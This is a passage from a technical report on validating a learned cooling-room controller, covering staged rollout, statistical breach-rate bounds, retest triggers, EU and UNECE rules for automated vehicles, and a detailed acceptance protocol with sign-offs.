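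Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty with safety monitors in cars. If a monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may not have been necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. In the cooling room, this means simulating the proposed actions from the recorded state. Shadow operation therefore doesn't give independent evidence of a low breach rate, because it relies on the simulator to predict whether the proposed actions would have caused a breach.

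The second stage gives the controller limited authority. It might run one room during staffed hours, with the checker set to switch to the thermostat a degree earlier than usual. Its actions now affect the room, so the operator can compare each day's peak temperature with a simulation of the same day. A few weeks of comparisons can reveal that the real room runs warmer than the simulated one, although it takes much longer to estimate how often rare breaches occur. In the third stage, the controller also runs at night and in more rooms.

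Evidence from service accumulates slowly. After 90 days without a breach in one room, the 95% upper bound on the daily breach rate is 3.3%, and after a year without one it is 0.8%. Salako and Muhammad cite a method called confidence bootstrapping, which plans each stage around the period for which existing evidence supports a forecast of failure-free operation. As days without a breach accumulate, the next stage can be longer or cover more rooms.

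With the uniform prior from the earlier forecasts, the operator can forecast a 95% chance of no breach over a period about one-nineteenth as long as the clean record. That period is four days after 90 clean real days, or 215 days if the operator also counts 4,000 clean simulated days as equal to real ones. The right length is probably between the two and depends on how closely the simulator's predictions have matched the real room so far, which makes that comparison the most valuable result of the early stages.

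The log has to show which software version and operating conditions each piece of evidence applies to. Salako and Muhammad propose recording both with each decision, along with the inputs, then counting failures separately for each set of conditions.

Monitoring has to continue after the last stage. Betschinske and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 requires this, including a check on whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate. RoboGate's monitor tracks the success rate over the last 100 cycles and warns if it drops by 5%. If that means five percentage points, a robot with a steady success rate of 95% has a 2.8% chance of triggering the warning in any window. The monitor is also poorly suited to rare breaches. If the collision rate rose from 0.1% to 1%, a window of 100 cycles would still have no collisions 37% of the time. For the cooling room, the daily peak temperature gives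 a much earlier warning than the breach count.

### Changes that call for new tests

The operator should decide before release which changes end the approval. Otherwise each small update will seem too minor to justify a new test.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, or any change to the safety filter, checker or thermostat | all of them, with new seeds |
| A replaced cooling unit, or a new or moved sensor | the comparison of simulator and room, then all of them on the corrected simulator |
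| New customers, or weather outside the tested range | random service days and the affected stress conditions |
| A fault in the simulator or the breach-counting script | every test that relied on it |
| A breach in service | the day of the breach in simulation, then all tests on the repaired system |

In the last three cases, the thermostat should run the room until the new results are in. The operator should watch for changes in conditions as carefully as changes in software. A change in conditions can be detected by comparing the month's loads, outdoor temperatures and equipment failures with the distribution in the contract.

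### What the law asks of automated driving

In road transport, regulators already decide whether a complex automated controller may enter service. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area or on a fixed route, as well as automated valet parking. It was in force, with amendments, in late 2026.

The manufacturer has to show that the vehicle doesn't increase risk compared with a manually driven one in similar service. It sets its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data where available, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the technology. It must then meet a target for overall risk and separate targets for each safety-relevant scenario. Using both kinds of target is similar to combining random days with a stress-scenario pack. The application also has to state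 the uncertainty of the results.

The approval authority checks the manufacturer's argument and tests selected functions on a track and in real traffic. It also simulates faults in individual units to see how the vehicle reacts. Manufacturers may use simulation if they show that it agrees with physical tests, but simulation can't replace the physical tests that the regulation prescribes.

The rules for fallback resemble those for the cooling room. If the vehicle reaches the edge of its permitted conditions, or a fault prevents it from driving, it must stop in the safest possible place. It may set off again only after a self-check or an operator confirms that the cause is gone. The manufacturer also needs a certified safety management system that covers design, testing and monitoring in service. The certificate lasts at most three years. The vehicle's log must identify the software version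 running at each event, so investigators can tell which approved version was involved.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment that took effect in March 2026, made it possible to produce unlimited numbers of vehicles with automated valet parking. Until then, manufacturers could register only 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type a year. The approval authority, not the manufacturer, sets the pass and fail criteria for valet parking. The car may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must not collide with anything that is in its path, crosses it or cuts in.

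That is a hard constraint, and it raises the same question as RoboGate's zero. In one of the tests, the tester places the smallest object the car has to detect in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or on a ramp. If these were eight random trials, a car that stopped every time could still have a failure rate of 31%. The authority can ask for more tests, and it has the manufacturer's other evidence, but all of this can still leave doubt about whether the car will always meet the requirement.

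On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a worldwide regulation for fully autonomous vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). In its notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation can take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulations, the drafts rely more on safety management, a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

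That approach makes sense for regulators who have to cover very different vehicles, but it lets the applicant choose many of the numbers. A cooling room's operator has no outside authority questioning its choices, so it has good reason to write them down before the first test.

### A protocol for the cooling room

Betschinske and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 separates the acceptance criterion, the level of risk the operator will tolerate, from the validation target, the test result that shows the criterion is met. The operator can derive the criterion for the cooling room from the earlier costs. Overheating once in 500 days would cancel the savings, so the operator sets the limit at half that rate, or 0.1% of days. The expected damage is then at most 20 dollars a day, against savings of 40 dollars.

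The system under test consists of the frozen learned controller with its safety filter, a checker with its own thermometer, and the thermostat. Every handover to the thermostat begins with full cooling. In normal operation, the thermostat starts cooling at 21.5 °C, because the earlier setting of 22 °C left too little margin for errors in the simulator.

The operator will approve this system only if the tests support four claims:

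1. It breaches either hard constraint on fewer than 0.1% of service days.
2. It has a breach in fewer than 5% of runs under each of the 18 stress conditions, each tested loss of cooling capacity up to 30% and each fault in a shared part.
3. Fewer than 1% of handovers after a failure of the learned controller lead to a breach.
4. It saves at least 5% of the thermostat's electricity on the same random days.

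A day counts as a breach day if the simulated room reaches 26.7 °C at any time, which allows for the simulator's error of 0.3 °C. The supply-air limit gets its own margin in the same way. The count uses true simulated temperatures, not sensor readings, and includes breaches after the thermostat has taken over.

As set out earlier, two of the ten weather years and four of the twenty customers are kept for acceptance, along with weather records from similar sites. The operator draws the acceptance seeds, all above 110,000, only after the supplier has frozen the system and handed over its hash. The report lists breaches by weather year.

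The operator expects to retrain the controller, so it spreads the 5% permitted error over several attempts in the decreasing shares described earlier. Since approval requires passing every test, each test in the first attempt can use that attempt's full 2.5% share.

| Test | Simulated days | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on the tests themselves | 11,000 | the script reports breaches by a deliberately slow controller, and a trial search finds a planted fault |
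| Random service days | up to 10,000 | the sequential score reaches 40, and the savings meet claim 4 |
| Stress pack, 18 conditions | 72 each, 1,296 in total | no breach |
| Capacity loss of 0, 10, 20 and 30% | 72 each, 288 in total | no breach, and recovery within 15 minutes |
| Forced handovers: output stuck at zero, output frozen, no response | 368 each, 1,104 in total | no breach |
| Faults in shared sensors, power, network and clock | 72 each, 288 in total | no breach |
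| Search within the ranges of the stress pack | 10,000 | no breach that the thermostat would have avoided |
| Thermostat alone on the random, stress and capacity-loss days | up to 11,584 | no breach on the stress and capacity-loss days |

At one second per simulated day, the whole programme takes less than 13 hours. The stress tests are strict enough that a controller with a 0.1% chance of a breach in each run would have a 73% chance of failing at least one of the 1,296 stress runs. The operator could choose longer tests that allow a few breaches, but it has to do so now.

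The random days use the earlier sequential test as their stopping rule, now comparing the 0.1% limit with a good rate of 0.01%. Each clean day therefore multiplies the score by about 1.0009, and each breach day divides it by 10. The score reaches 40, the level required for approval, after 4,097 days with no breach, 6,655 with one or 9,213 with two. A third breach before approval ends the test, because the score could no longer reach 40 within 10,000 days. A controller with a true rate of 0.01% passes this part about 95% of the time, while one at the 0.1% limit passes at most 2.5% of the time.

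The possible outcomes are also fixed. If all tests pass, the controller goes into shadow operation. If the random-day test ends before the score reaches 40, the thermostat stays in charge and the report records no verdict. If the learned system fails in any other way, it is rejected. If the thermostat fails one of its tests, the operator must fix it before anything else proceeds, because it is already running the room. A second attempt needs new seeds, a score of 120, 94 repeats of each stress condition and 477 of each handover.

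Shadow operation lasts 30 days. The controller advances to live operation if it responded every minute, if conditions stayed within the tested range and if the checker raised no more than one false alarm per thousand checks. It then controls one room during staffed hours for 90 days. The operator extends its use only if there is no breach and the daily peaks stay within 0.3 °C of the simulated peaks. One breach at any stage returns the room to thermostat control.

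Three people sign the plan before testing and the report afterwards. The supplier's engineer confirms which version was tested. A tester from outside the development team confirms the results and lists every earlier attempt, including failed ones. The manager responsible for the room decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and can refuse even if the controller passed every test. The manager's approval states the version, the conditions it covers and the changes that would void it, and it expires after a year.
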